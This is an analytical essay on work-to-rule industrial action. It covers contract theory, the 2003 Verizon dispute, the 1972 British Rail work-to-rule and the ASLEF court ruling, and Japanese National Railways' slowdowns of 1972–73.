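# Work-to-rule actions and how much organizations depend on unwritten employee judgment

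## What working to rule is and what it can show

A work-to-rule is a form of industrial action in which employees collectively follow the written rules of their job to the letter and do nothing more. They still come to work, carry out their orders and draw their pay, but the service often slows and sometimes nearly stops. The French call it *grève du zèle*, a strike of zeal, and the Italians call it *sciopero bianco*, a white strike. Railway crews, postal workers, air traffic controllers, teachers and doctors have all used it. Writers on organizations have long taken it as evidence that a workplace depends on things its employees do that nobody has written down. Whether a particular dispute is good evidence of this depends on what the staff stopped doing and what else slowed the work at the time.

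The Office québécois de la langue française, Quebec's authority on French usage, defines working to rule (*grève du zèle*) as applying instructions to the letter and so slowing the work. It notes that some employees also refuse any task outside their job description, which is a different act. A driver who tests every light on a truck before leaving the depot is applying a rule more fully than usual, while one who will not help load the truck because loading is not in the job description is refusing work that no rule covers.

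### Related forms of action

In a strike, employees stop working and normally lose their pay. In a sick-out, they report ill together, as Milwaukee's police did for four days in January 1971 until a court issued an injunction. In an overtime ban, they work only their contracted hours; United Airlines cancelled about 150 flights in May 2000 when its pilots declined overtime. In a go-slow (a slowdown, in American usage), they deliberately cut their pace or output, whether or not any rule justifies it. In July 2011, right-handed engineers at the airline Qantas announced that they would use their tools with the left hand only. This was a go-slow rather than a work-to-rule because no manual prescribes working that way.

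Disputes seldom involve only one type of action. Time magazine described a slowdown by some 300,000 British railway workers who refused all overtime and, in the same week, began to observe all 240 regulations in the British Railways rule book. Guards made elaborate checks of doors and couplings and counted the contents of first-aid kits. Drivers took 25-minute tea breaks, which left many trains standing between stations. For several days about half the country's passenger trains ran late or not at all, but the rule book was not the only cause. The refusal of overtime would probably have led to some cancellations even without the extra checks, and the tea breaks look more like a go-slow, unless the rules entitled drivers to take them wherever they were.

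Staff often work to rule because the law forbids them to strike. German doctors, who may not strike, did it in 2003 to protest planned caps on insurance payments. Another reason is to take action without losing wages. *Work-to-rule* (2006), a guide that the website libcom.org adapted from a text by the Industrial Workers of the World, an American union, recommends the tactic for this reason. An English court ruled in 1972 that literal compliance can breach an employment contract, so the guide overstates the tactic's safety when it says that nobody can get into trouble for following the rules.

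A union may also prefer working to rule for tactical reasons. Labor Notes' *Working to Rule Builds Pressure from Within* (2005), written by a technician and union steward at the American telephone company Verizon, describes a dispute there in 2003. Verizon had prepared for a strike by lining up 30,000 managers and replacement workers for installation and repairs, hiring extra security, and reportedly reserving eight months' worth of hotel rooms. These preparations cost millions of dollars a day, and the company had to keep them going as long as a strike remained possible. The unions therefore kept their members at work, where they earned wages while Verizon continued paying for the preparations.

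### Why written rules leave gaps

If a set of rules told employees everything they had to do, following it exactly would do no harm. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation, and they regard nearly all real contracts as incomplete. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) summarize the usual explanation, that the future is hard to anticipate, and add that a court can enforce only the broad outlines of a deal. In their example, a judge can find out whether a wedding caterer served food, but not whether the cake was any good. A clause requiring good cake would therefore be useless in a dispute, even though it would be easy to write.

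The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn had noticed something similar much earlier. In a 1931 passage quoted in Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he wrote that a contract is a framework which "almost never accurately indicates real working relations". He thought it gives people a rough indication around which their dealings vary, some guidance in cases of doubt, and a standard to appeal to when relations break down. People working under such a contract do not consult it from hour to hour.

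Some knowledge also cannot be fully put into words. The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), uses the Greek word *mētis* for skill that comes only from practice. A beginner who has read instructions for riding a bicycle will still fall off. A harbour pilot knows the currents, sandbars and winds of one port, which no general manual for ships could cover. Shipping companies and their insurers accept that this knowledge must take precedence over the captain's more general knowledge of navigation.

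Rules can also conflict. The Verizon technicians worked under federal transport regulations, company standards for fixing cables and a company policy on keeping customers informed. Each makes sense alone, but they all take time from the same working day, so a technician with six jobs to finish has to decide which matters most given the street and the weather. People who write instructions for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, face the same difficulty.

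### What an employer buys

An employer who cannot foresee what work will be needed can still hire someone to do it. The economist Herbert Simon gave the standard account of how in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). He distinguished a sales contract from an employment contract and asked when two rational parties would prefer the second. In a sales contract, they agree in advance on a task *x* and a price *w*. In an employment contract, they agree in advance on a wage, also written *w*, and a set *X* of tasks that the worker will accept, and the employer picks *x* from that set later, when the situation is known. The employer's satisfaction is F₁(*x*) − a₁*w* and the worker's is F₂(*x*) + a₂*w*, where F₁ and F₂ give the value of the task to each party and a₁ and a₂ give the weight each puts on money.

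An example with invented numbers shows the advantage of choosing the task later. A shopkeeper wants help tomorrow, either at the counter or in the stockroom. On a busy day, counter work is worth 100 to the shopkeeper and stockroom work 40. On a quiet day, counter work is worth 20 and stockroom work 80. Busy and quiet days are equally likely, so either task has an expected value of 60 if they agree on it today. If the shopkeeper can wait and choose in the morning, the expected value is 90, the average of 100 and 80. An assistant who minds both tasks equally loses nothing by leaving the choice open, so the employment contract is much better. But if the assistant hates the stockroom and wants 35 more in wages to accept the risk of being sent there, the shopkeeper's 90 falls to 55, and a contract for counter work alone is better. Employers' authority is therefore limited, because each additional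 task gives the employer more to choose from but raises the wage if the employee dislikes it.

The 1951 model explains why employment contracts are deliberately open-ended, but it cannot explain a work-to-rule. Employees who work to rule stay within the range of acceptable orders and carry out every order they receive. Under the model, the employer would lose nothing, because naming a task determines everything about it, including how well the worker does it.

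In 1975, Oliver Williamson distinguished between perfunctory and consummate cooperation. Perfunctory cooperation is the minimum that an employer can enforce. Consummate cooperation is what the purpose of the job calls for, including using judgment, filling gaps and taking the initiative. Hart and Moore use the same terms for performance within the letter of the contract and performance within its spirit. They call deliberately withholding consummate cooperation "shading", and give working to rule as one example.

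Their model also gives a reason for shading. In the model, each party to a contract feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits. The party's aggrievement, *a*, is the shortfall between that outcome and the actual one. An aggrieved party feels better after imposing a loss on the other side, and chooses to impose a loss of θ*a*, where θ is between 0 and 1. For example, an employee whose contract allows a bonus of up to $1,000 feels entitled to all of it. If the employee receives $400, the aggrievement is $600. If θ is one half, the employee withholds enough cooperation to cost the employer $300.

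Hart and Moore say that θ stands for both the desire and the ability to shade. A large loss during a work-to-rule may therefore mean that the employer depends heavily on unwritten cooperation, which gives the staff a great ability to do harm, or equally that the staff are very angry. Hart and Moore call their behavioural assumptions strong and know of no single experiment that supports them exactly. They also have in mind shading that an outsider cannot observe, whereas a union usually announces a work-to-rule.

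An employer could get round the problem by replacing uncooperative staff if the replacements were as good. *Understanding the Employment Relation* (Williamson, Wachter and Harris, 1975) examines jobs in which employees learn job-specific skills and knowledge by doing the work, so even a qualified newcomer performs worse than the person already there. Experienced staff in such jobs can withhold skills and knowledge that the employer cannot get elsewhere at short notice.

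### The argument from work-to-rule

Forty years after his first model, Simon argued more broadly in *Organizations and Markets* (1991) that economists who explain organizations only through contracts, incentives and self-interest leave out authority, coordination and identification, meaning employees' habit of taking the organization's goals as their own. He offered the work-to-rule as evidence. Workers in labour disputes, including air traffic controllers, often slow work by obeying operating rules literally. An organization that works well must therefore be getting more than obedience from its staff.

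Scott makes the larger claim that any planned order simplifies the real activity and leaves out essential features of it, and the work-to-rule is his best illustration. Because production depends on informal practices and improvisations "that could never be codified", employees who merely follow the rules with care "can virtually halt production". He concludes that formal order is always, to a considerable degree, parasitic on informal processes that it does not recognize and cannot create by itself. He applies the same argument to collective farms and planned cities, which he thinks failed because the planners relied on their scheme and suppressed the local practice that might have made it work.

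The argument has force, but it infers the cause of a stoppage too quickly. A stoppage shows that staff normally do something other than follow the rules, but not that what they do could never be codified. If a railway's rule book requires an inspection that no longer serves any purpose, and guards quietly skip it, a work-to-rule will bring the inspection back and delay the trains. The delay then comes from one bad rule, which a manager could easily remove. Scott supports the general claim with a single industrial dispute, at the equipment maker Caterpillar, where workers returned to the engineers' inefficient procedures and gave up quicker ones they had devised themselves. The company may well have been able to write those quicker methods down.

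A work-to-rule also does not show that organizations would do better with fewer rules, and Scott says he is not making a blanket case against bureaucratic planning. *Rulebooks in Relational Contracts*, a paper by economists at the University of Hong Kong, Michigan State University and the University of Essex, starts from the observation that rules are widely used even though they may stifle initiative. Even firms that credit their success to employees' discretion go through phases of urging them to follow standard procedures. Those firms presumably benefit from the procedures, but an observer can learn little about the benefits from a work-to-rule, because staff keep following the rules throughout.

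Union writers put the popular version more strongly than Scott does. The libcom guide describes the tactic as following the rules "so strictly that nothing gets done". In one of its examples, French railway crews who were forbidden to strike inspected every bridge on the line and consulted one another about each, so no train ran on time. The guide gives no date, place or source for the story.

### What staff withhold

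When employees retreat to the written rules they can withhold three different things, and the Verizon dispute has good examples of two of them.

One is gap-filling judgment, which means using the organization's goals to decide what to do when the rules don't cover the situation, are vague or conflict. In a fact sheet, the union at Verizon told members, "Never use your own judgment—ask!" So when technicians met a slightly tricky job that they would normally have worked out themselves, they phoned a manager and waited for the manager to come and tell them what to do.

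Another is the tolerated shortcut, a breach of a written rule that managers know about and allow because the work depends on it. Verizon suggested that technicians running a cable up a building should fix a ring to the wall every 18 inches. On brick walls they often left the rings out. During the dispute they went back to the truck or the garage for the special hammer and pounded in every ring. They also followed company rules against using fire escapes and customers' ladders, and waited for someone to bring them a ladder. The IWW's *Working to Rule*, the text behind the libcom guide, describes a tacit understanding of this kind in almost every job, shared even by the managers who are supposed to enforce the rules.

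Extra effort is work beyond what the contract requires, such as taking on voluntary overtime or, for a shop assistant, arriving a quarter of an hour before paid time to switch on the lights and fill the till. Hart and Moore assume that consummate performance is little or no harder for a person than the perfunctory kind. That is plausible for judgment, since an experienced technician may find it easier to solve a problem than to stand about waiting for a manager, but less so for extra effort, since an unpaid quarter of an hour every morning is a real burden. When staff stop giving extra effort, the employer finds that it has too few paid hours, and could fix this by paying for more.

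Working to rule tests Scott's claim directly only when workers stop using their judgment to fill gaps in the rules. Tolerated shortcuts are a mixed case. Knowing which rules are safe to break, and on which days, takes a kind of judgment, but if a shortcut is always safe, the employer can make it the rule.

Staff can also read a rule obstructively, choosing the interpretation that most delays the work. Verizon wanted technicians to make five "points of contact" with each customer, including an update during the job. Faults were often far from the customer's home, so technicians drove to the customer to give the update in person, drove back to the fault, and made the trip again at the end of the day. A telephone call would surely have met the purpose of the policy. Choosing to drive took judgment, which the technicians used against the company. An early IWW pamphlet, *Following The "Book of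 Rules"*, openly presents strict obedience to the railway rule book as another way of "interfering with service".

### The work-to-rule as a natural experiment

On an ordinary day, nobody can tell how much of an organization's output comes from staff following its rules and how much from what they add beyond the rules, because they do both at once. During a work-to-rule, staff withhold part of what they add. This makes the action something like a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes one factor and so allows its effect to be estimated. The researcher compares the service during the action with the service before it or, better, with a similar service elsewhere that had no dispute.

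Unfortunately a work-to-rule rarely changes one factor only. As a rough approximation,

*L* = *p* × (*J* + *T* + *E* + *O*) − *M*

where *L* is the loss that an observer can measure. *J*, *T* and *E* are the losses that would follow if all the staff withheld judgment, tolerated shortcuts and extra effort, and *O* is the loss that obstructive readings would add. The share of staff who take part is *p*, and *M* is the amount that managers win back by countermeasures such as doing the work themselves.

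Two work-to-rule actions can lead to similar reported falls in output even when one workplace depends on judgment much more than the other. A hypothetical depot normally completes 100 repairs a day. If all its staff took part, it would lose 50 of them: 10 through missing judgment, 10 through lost shortcuts, 15 through lost overtime and 15 through obstructive readings of the rules. Only 60% of staff take part, which reduces the loss to 30, and managers make up 5 of those, so repairs fall by 25. At a second depot with the same normal output, staff withhold only judgment, and full participation would reduce repairs by 40. Again 60% take part, but managers can't make up any of the loss, so repairs fall by 24, although this depot depends on judgment four times as much as the first.

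A work-to-rule action can therefore make an organization look more or less dependent on employees' judgment than it is. The effect is exaggerated if staff interpret rules obstructively or stop working overtime, and reduced if few staff take part or managers work hard to limit the disruption. Some dependence also stays hidden because staff never withdraw all their judgment. Air traffic controllers working to rule, for example, still have to keep aircraft apart, which they can't do by following rules alone.

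Adding up the parts is a simplification. Where work passes from one person to the next, a few determined people at a bottleneck can hold up everyone and cause a loss far out of proportion to their number. Delays can also overlap, as when a crew already waiting for a manager loses no more time because the ladder is late too.

The same slowdown can cause a backlog in one organization and go unnoticed in another, depending on slack, the spare capacity that lets a system absorb slower work without a growing queue. Consider a sorting office that receives 950 letters an hour and can handle 1,000. If its staff become 10 per cent slower, it handles 900 an hour, and 400 letters lie unsorted after an eight-hour shift. If an office with the same post but a capacity of 1,200 slows by the same 10 per cent, it can still handle 1,080, and the public notices nothing. Unions choose when to act and naturally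 prefer times when slack is short, which is one way a work-to-rule falls well below the standard of a good natural experiment.

The Verizon account shows how hard the terms can be to determine. Participation was uneven. Call-centre staff found it hard to work to rule because supervisors scheduled and watched every minute of their day, so they wore red on Thursdays and propped picket signs against their desks. Their jobs may have left them little judgment to withhold, or they may have had plenty but been unable to withhold it unnoticed. The outdoor technicians had more freedom but worked apart, and none of them could be sure what the others were doing. Verizon sent its extra managers out to follow union members and catch them making mistakes.

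Even in the most striking example, the loss is hard to measure. Each morning the technicians spent 20 minutes, about 4 per cent of an eight-hour day, on a truck safety check, with one at the controls and one inspecting the lights and the lift. On some mornings a hundred trucks stood in one garage with their lifts turning in the air. A union official said this drove managers crazy. Labor Notes does not report how many repairs were delayed or installations missed, and the settlement, which it calls a "defensive victory", followed a campaign that also included demonstrations, newspaper advertisements and pressure on legislators.

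The railway, postal, air traffic and police disputes in the following sections are better documented, though none has a complete record. The same questions apply to each: which of the three things the staff withheld, whether they chose obstructive readings of the rules, how many of them took part, how managers responded, how much slack the service had, and how much of the recorded loss withheld judgment could explain after accounting for other causes.

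## The British railway work-to-rule of 1972 and the court ruling on it

In April 1972 the three unions at British Rail, the state-owned railway, began a work-to-rule over pay that disrupted trains across the country. Within five weeks, the dispute had led the Court of Appeal to rule on whether employees can break their contracts by obeying their employer's rules. Lawyers in Britain and Canada still cite the judgment, which also describes how railway staff used the rule book in ways that went well beyond obeying it.

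### The pay claim and the action

The unions wanted an immediate rise costing 14 per cent of the wage bill. According to Hansard (1972), the official record of Parliament, the employment secretary, Maurice Macmillan, told the Commons on 17 April that the British Railways Board had offered 11 per cent. Both sides had then invited Alex Jarratt to chair last-minute talks, and he proposed 12 per cent at once, with the rest of the claim to follow on 1 January 1973. The unions turned this down. Macmillan said on 10 May that Jarratt's proposal would have raised the lowest basic rate from £17.20 a week to £19.65 in May and £20 in January (Hansard, 1972). The unions wanted £20 in May, which was 35 pence a week more for those eight months, with matching increases for the higher grades.

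The action began at midnight on Sunday 16 April. The unions told their members to refuse overtime, rest-day work and Sunday work, and to follow the rule book strictly. The railway employed about 300,000 people. The Press reported that thousands of passengers packed London's commuter stations during Monday's rush hours, waiting for trains that did not run (*Railwaymen told to hold ballot*, 1972). Some attacked station staff, and police went to several stations.

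The railway never stopped completely, though observers had predicted that no trains would run by Wednesday. *Rail to road golden chance* (1972), an article in the road haulage magazine Commercial Motor, quoted a freight company whose trains between London and Glasgow were still running that week, though late. Other freight moved to the roads. One haulier in the south of England had found work for 100 vehicles by Wednesday, and goods were piling up at the depots of National Carriers, which relied on rail for long distances. According to Hansard for 3 May, the Post Office had no precise figures for mail but said many letters arrived a day late and parcels two days late.

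These reports are too rough to show the size of the loss. In his statements of 17 April, 25 April and 10 May, Macmillan described the disruption but did not say how many trains British Rail had cancelled. British Rail estimated that it lost £13.2 million in revenue to industrial action in 1972, compared with £1.1 million in 1971 (Hansard, 1976). But the 1972 figure covers the whole year, and the minister who gave it had no comparable estimate of what the railway saved by running fewer trains.

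Services were also poor before the official start. The Press described London's commuters as already worn down by long delays, and Macmillan later said that unofficial action had gone on for about ten days before the government went to court on 19 April. Comparing services with the previous week would therefore understate the effect of the dispute.

The government went to court under the new Industrial Relations Act 1971, which allowed it to seek a cooling-off period. Hansard shows that trains were running almost normally by 25 April. Talks then failed, the unions decided to resume the action from midnight on 11 May, and the government asked for a compulsory ballot of the workforce. The dispute ended in June with a pay rise of 13.5 per cent. Paterson (1972), in *The 1972 rail pay dispute*, blamed Macmillan's improvised tactics for prolonging the dispute and probably for increasing the rise,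 so the size of the rise is poor evidence of how much the action disrupted trains.

### How much overtime could explain

Refusing overtime would have caused much of the disruption even without the work-to-rule. The MP Sydney Bidwell told the Commons on 25 April that railwaymen were sick of working 60 hours or more a week to earn a living wage. Someone who normally works 60 hours, with a basic week of 40, works a third less after refusing overtime. Not everyone worked that much, but *Rail Go Slow* (1968), an article in the partisan magazine Socialist Standard, concluded from a dispute that year that the railways needed an enormous amount of overtime to run efficiently.

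Other disputes give some idea of how much an overtime ban can disrupt train services. British Rail cancelled about one in six trains in its southern region when staff refused overtime in 1989, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Commuters Jog, Hitchhike in London Walkout*. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working life, reports that ScotRail cancelled a quarter of its trains during an unofficial overtime ban by drivers. By late January 1974, a drivers' ban had stopped Sunday services for seven weeks, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.K. trains stop*.

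The 1972 ban may well have done more damage, because all three unions took part and a train needs several people at once. Moderate shortages in separate grades can therefore add up to a large one. In a hypothetical case where 15 per cent of trains have no driver and, independently, 15 per cent have no guard, about 28 per cent cannot run. The work-to-rule and the overtime ban started together, so no one can separate their effects by looking at the service on any one day. Even if every driver had applied the rules as usual, losses of the size seen in 1989 and at ScotRail would have stranded many commuters.

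Refusing overtime withholds extra effort, so only the strict observance of the rule book bears on judgment.

### The engine rule and the delay rule

The rule that lawyers most often quote from the dispute required drivers to satisfy themselves that the engine was in proper order before setting off. In *The TTC and "Work to Rule"*, David Doorey (2011), a Canadian professor of labour law, points out that a driver can take some time to be satisfied or can be satisfied very quickly. The rule, as he quotes it, sets no time and lists no parts to inspect, so the driver has to decide how much checking is enough. Drivers make that decision every working day, and they still had to make it during the dispute.

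A few extra minutes spent checking each train can cause growing delays if they exceed the slack in the timetable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a train arrives at a terminus platform every 20 minutes and stands there for 15, including 5 for the driver's check. That leaves 5 minutes of slack between trains. If the check takes 8 minutes, each train leaves 3 minutes late, but the platform is clear before the next one arrives. If the check takes 15 minutes, each train occupies the platform for 25, and the next has to wait outside. The first train leaves 10 minutes late, the second 15 and the third 20. Over four hours, the platform handles nine trains instead of twelve.

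The same rule book told staff to make every effort to help the trains run and to prevent avoidable delay. According to the facts set out in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, the Court of Appeal case against the train drivers' union, the action meant reading requirements such as the engine rule in an unreasonably literal way and ignoring the rule about delay. A driver who followed both rules would have checked the engine well enough to run it safely and then left. So although the tactic is called a work-to-rule, the staff were not following all the rules.

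A driver could reply that time spent on a safety check is not avoidable delay. The delay rule does not settle the point, because it leaves staff to judge which delays are avoidable. British Rail had foreseen that its other rules might slow the trains and had written the delay rule to prevent this, but it worked only if staff wanted the trains to run.

### The ruling

The 1971 Act's definition of industrial action short of a strike made breach of contract the central question in the case. Lord Shepherd read out the definition in the House of Lords, as recorded in Hansard for 19 April. It required that the workers intend to interfere with production or services and that at least some of them be breaking their employment contracts. The intention was obvious, so the government could get its ballot only if there was also a breach.

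The unions asked how anyone could break a contract by complying with the employer's own rules. The MP Gerald Nabarro had already asked whether railwaymen who obeyed an order to stop working to rule would then be breaking their contracts, and Lord Popplewell had asked in the Lords whether working normally meant ignoring the safety rules. The government's spokesman replied that it was only asking staff to observe the rules "as they always are observed".

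On 19 May the three appeal judges, Denning, Buckley and Roskill (1972), ruled for the government. They considered the overtime ban separately from the literal reading of the rule book. Staff had no duty to work on Sundays or rest days and could refuse even if they meant to be obstructive. Some had a limited duty to work nine hours instead of eight when the roster required it, so refusing the ninth hour was a breach. Working to a literal reading of the rule book was also a breach, and each judge explained why in a different way.

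Lord Denning's first ground was that employees must read the rules reasonably. The rules have to fit together, and their meaning depends partly on how staff have applied them in practice. Denning said that rules read this way let the railway run efficiently and safely, and that it stops only when people read them unreasonably, as when a driver takes too long examining an engine. The Postmaster-General had defended the Post Office's rules in much the same way in 1962. Denning presented his claim as common knowledge and cited no evidence about how long a proper check took.

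Denning's second ground was that employees who act together to disrupt the undertaking break their contracts even if each act would otherwise be lawful, because "what makes it wrong is the object with which it is done". This goes much further than the first ground. It also fits badly with the court's view that staff could refuse to work on rest days for any purpose. Denning said that an employee bent on disruption could not plead a 40-hour week as an excuse, but two years later, in *Gascol Conversions Ltd v Mercer*, he said that one advantage of a contract with a short basic week was that employees could ban overtime without breaching it.

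Lord Justice Buckley assumed in the unions' favour that their instruction did not breach the contract's express terms, so his reasoning did not depend on anyone having misread a rule. But the commercial purpose of the contracts was to run a railway, and the unions accepted that they meant to make this difficult or impossible. He held that deliberately defeating the purpose of a commercial contract breaches an implied term, which is an unwritten term that the law reads into the agreement. An employee's duty is to serve the employer faithfully within the requirements of the contract, so the employer cannot use that duty to demand excess hours or unsafe work.

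The unions' counsel had argued that the men were merely withdrawing goodwill. Lord Justice Roskill accepted that goodwill is irrelevant in legal theory, since a surly employee can perform a contract perfectly and a willing one can break it despite honest efforts. But he doubted that goodwill and performance could be separated so clearly in practice, because work done without goodwill may easily breach an express or implied term. His judgment is the most cautious of the three, and it gives an employee little help in telling when withdrawing goodwill becomes a breach.

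Buckley's duty comes close to consummate cooperation, which Hart and Moore assume no court can enforce. The court could find a breach here because the unions had issued a public instruction and acknowledged its purpose. If a single driver had taken twenty minutes over an engine without a union instruction, an employer would have struggled to show that the driver was being obstructive rather than careful.

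### Objections and later cases

The unions' argument assumes that the rule book and the contract are the same thing. According to Brightmine's summary for employers, *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)* (1972), the court answered that works rules are not in themselves contractual. They are guides to how staff should do the work, and an employee can follow a guide in a way that defeats the purpose of the work. This seems right, but the unions could still object that an employer who writes vague rules, and may discipline staff for ignoring them, should bear some of the consequences when staff take them seriously.

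Doorey thinks the court favoured employers by treating the action as an attempt to do harm and ignoring that the workers were pursuing their own economic interests. Doorey also says the case created a term in every British and Canadian employment contract that obliges employees to further the employer's economic interest at all times. That overstates Buckley's version, which applies only within the requirements of the contract, but it more fairly describes where Denning's motive test would lead. Ontario's labour law follows similar reasoning. It defines a strike to include concerted activity designed to limit output, so transit staff there who are barred from striking may not work to rule either.

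McAlpine and Cabrelli (2020), in *Industrial Action and Statutory Immunities*, raise a more technical objection to the motive test, which is that contract law is normally concerned with what a party did, not why. They also cite the legal scholar Brian Napier, who argued in 1972 that workers in a dispute want better pay, not disruption for its own sake. Napier is right about the ultimate aim, but the railway unions pursued it through disruption. As Macmillan observed, industrial action had little object unless it caused some dislocation. The objection therefore weakens Denning's reasoning more than Buckley's, which requires only an intention to defeat the work.

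Under the 1971 Act, the ruling made it safer for an unregistered union to call a full strike, or ban voluntary overtime, than to tell its members to work to rule. The Act penalized anyone who induced workers to break their contracts, but gave unions some protection if they gave notice of a strike. Paterson noticed that this provision did not mention lesser forms of action.

In 1992 *Ticehurst v British Telecommunications* extended the duty of faithful service beyond how employees interpret rules. A manager had joined a union campaign to withdraw goodwill, and the court found that she had breached the duty. The extension matters because much of a manager's contribution is judgment that no rule book specifies. Under this ruling, an employee who deliberately withholds judgment to put pressure on the employer may be breaking the contract even without misreading a rule.

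*Burgess v Stevedoring Services* (2002) limited the duty. Dockers in Bermuda had banned overtime, and the Privy Council in London, which hears final appeals from the island, held that they had not broken their contracts. Lord Hoffmann said that people who refuse work altogether outside their obligations, such as going in on a Sunday, "do not have to have any reason at all". Performing contractual duties obstructively might still be industrial action. *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited*, a note by Thompsons Solicitors, a law firm that acts for unions, welcomed the result but warned against relying on it. The union at that port assigned workers to overtime gangs, and nobody had to work overtime until assigned, so a British court could easily treat a later case differently.

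English law therefore allows one part of a typical work-to-rule, withholding extra effort that the contract does not require, but not the other, reading the rules obstructively. The court's finding of obstruction does not show how much disruption the action caused, because one unreasonable instruction was enough for a breach, however many trains it delayed.

### Shortcuts or obstructive readings

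Railway historians offer a different explanation of why working to rule was so effective. *Do as I say, not as I do!*, an article from Railway Work, Life & Death, a British project on accidents to railway staff, describes how men in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries learned the job from colleagues. They picked up shortcuts that managers had not endorsed and that sometimes broke the rules, because they could not keep to time without them. The railway was to some degree "predicated upon rule-breaking", so a union could slow it badly by telling its members to follow the rules. The historian Mike Esbester adds that the shortcuts often put the men's own safety at risk.

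The project's accident records contain enough cases to show that shortcuts were common, but not how much time they saved. The records also cover only occasions when something went wrong, and most of the evidence dates from about sixty years before 1972. A reader of the article objected that staff in 1972 had searched the rules for what they were not obliged to do, rather than suddenly performing safety duties they usually skipped. The reader argued that someone who followed the same rules precisely, with no wish to cause delay, would have acted differently. Esbester had not come across the 1972 dispute before and accepted the point.

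The engine rule supports the reader's view. A driver who glances over an engine and is honestly satisfied has complied with the rule, so drivers who check for longer during a dispute are not restoring a step they had been skipping. Other rules may fit the historians' account better. In the earlier British slowdown that Time described, guards counted the contents of first-aid kits. If a rule required the count, guards had presumably been skipping it on ordinary days, and following the rule would have slowed work even without a hostile reading of it.

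Denning's reasoning does not show which of the two explanations is right. If rules mean what staff have taken them to mean in practice, then a shortcut that everybody takes becomes part of the reasonable reading, and a driver who gives it up is being unreasonable. The government's request that staff observe the safety rules as they always had is ambiguous in the same way, because it would cover both sensible interpretation and habitual rule-breaking. British Rail could have separated the two explanations only by running a depot for a week with normal overtime and with staff following every rule in good faith, including the one about delay. Any loss in that week would have come from staff not taking shortcuts.

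The two explanations imply that the railway depended on judgment to different degrees. The MP Harry Legge-Bourke asked Macmillan why chaos should follow when people work to rule, and whether the government should change the rule book. Changing it would have worked for shortcuts that were always safe, but less well for those that staff had to judge case by case.

Drivers who read a rule obstructively reveal a dependence on their judgment that is harder to remove, though the stoppage exaggerates its size. A railway that tells drivers to be satisfied with their engines relies on them to stop checking at a sensible point. In 1972 the drivers deliberately interpreted the rule in a way that slowed their work, and they probably lost more time than a driver with no view on the dispute would have. British Rail could have limited the damage by replacing the engine rule with a list of parts to check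 and a few minutes for each. But a driver who finished the list and then heard an unfamiliar noise would still have had to decide whether to take the train out.

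## Japanese National Railways, 1972–1973

In the early 1970s, the two main unions at Japanese National Railways (JNR), the state-owned network, repeatedly slowed the trains around Tokyo by following safety rules with exaggerated care. They called the tactic *junpō tōsō*, the law-abiding struggle. The slowdowns led to two riots by commuters. Kokurō, the larger union, had about 230,000 members, including conductors and station staff. Dōrō had about 50,000, of whom some 40,000 were drivers. The campaign is unusually useful for judging what a work-to-rule can do because the unions also held a one-day strike on the same lines, and figures exist for both.

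### Why the unions chose it

JNR staff, unlike staff at Japan's private railways, could not legally strike. Article 17 of the labour law for public corporations banned every act that impeded normal operations, and Article 18 provided for the dismissal of anyone who broke the ban. A judgment published by the Courts of Japan, on twelve Dōrō officials whom JNR had dismissed over an action in March 1961, records the union's account of the ban's origin. In that account, General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the Allied occupation, wrote to the prime minister in July 1948 that public employees must not strike or use delaying tactics, and the government turned his letter into an emergency order and then into statute. Staff got arbitration in exchange, but the union argued that the government had cut or delayed the awards between 1949 and 1957, costing railway workers 22.7 billion yen. The court rejected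 the officials' claims.

The unions sometimes struck anyway, but a short strike could easily fail. Nakano, a former leader of the drivers' union in Chiba, east of Tokyo, explains in his memoir, *History of Doro-Chiba and Japanese Labor Movement*, that managers could defeat a two-hour strike with ten drivers from outside the union. The strikers still got punished. In May 1971 his depot struck without stopping any trains. Managers could not so easily replace a driver who stayed in the cab and drove slowly.

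The ban on impeding normal operations was broad enough to cover a work-to-rule, and the government treated the tactic as illegal. After the strikes and slow running of April 1972, JNR punished 38,772 people, the most in its history, according to Nagasawa's *上尾事件と国労高崎* ("The Ageo Incident and Kokurō Takasaki"). It dismissed about 40 of them. The name "law-abiding" therefore gave staff little legal protection, though it let them tell the public that they were only driving safely. Literal compliance likewise gave British railway staff little legal protection that year. In February 1973, the two unions promised to give up the tactic once they regained the right to strike, which suggests that they mainly saw it as a substitute for striking.

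### How drivers slowed the trains

One method was to strictly obey the alarm of the automatic train stop (ATS), a device that alerts the driver when a train approaches a stop signal and applies the brakes if the driver does not react. Drivers who did this could not keep to the timetable. Dōrō used this method in a dispute in 1967 and again nationwide in April 1972.

In Nakano's account of the collision at Funabashi station on 28 March 1972, a power failure had put out a signal, and the line's reserve supply was missing. Trains ran two and a half minutes apart, so a driver who stopped for the ATS alarm would have caused a long delay. JNR had told drivers to release the ATS in such an emergency and go forward slowly. One train ran into another standing at the station, injuring several hundred passengers, and police arrested the driver. Nakano complains that managers usually ordered drivers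 to ignore the operating rules, then blamed them for doing so after an accident.

Nakano campaigned for the arrested driver and had a strong motive to blame management. But if he describes the instruction correctly, JNR had both ordered and tolerated the shortcut that drivers gave up when they obeyed the alarm. The shortcut required some judgment, since a driver who released the ATS had to decide how slowly to go with no working signal ahead. JNR could have relied less on that judgment by installing reliable reserve power, or by running fewer trains with longer gaps between them.

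In March 1973 Dōrō introduced a different method, which it called super-safe driving. Kokurō had surveyed dangers on the network that winter and put the results in a "danger white paper". Dōrō used the paper to design tactics focused on obstructions at level crossings and on long-distance locomotives. Drivers went slower and slower, and a 37-minute journey could take three and a half hours, according to Tokyo Weekender.

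Drivers can nearly always justify approaching a crossing a little more slowly, much as British drivers could justify inspecting the engine for longer. But a driver applying a safety rule in good faith seems very unlikely to make a journey almost six times as long, even if some of the delay presumably came from waiting behind other slow trains. Super-safe driving looks like an obstructive reading of the rules at best, and more like a go-slow wherever no rule required the lower speed.

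### Cancellations, passengers and injuries

Nagasawa lists the effects of each action on JNR's commuter lines in the Tokyo area. All were work-to-rule actions except the strike of 27 April 1972, though the entry for 8–10 February 1973 also includes a half-day strike.

| Dates | Stated aim | Trains cancelled | Passengers affected | Injured |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3–26 April 1972 | Against punishments; spring wage round | 1,231 | 533,000 | 30 |
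| 27 April | Spring wage round (strike) | 3,311 | 5.68 million | 18 |
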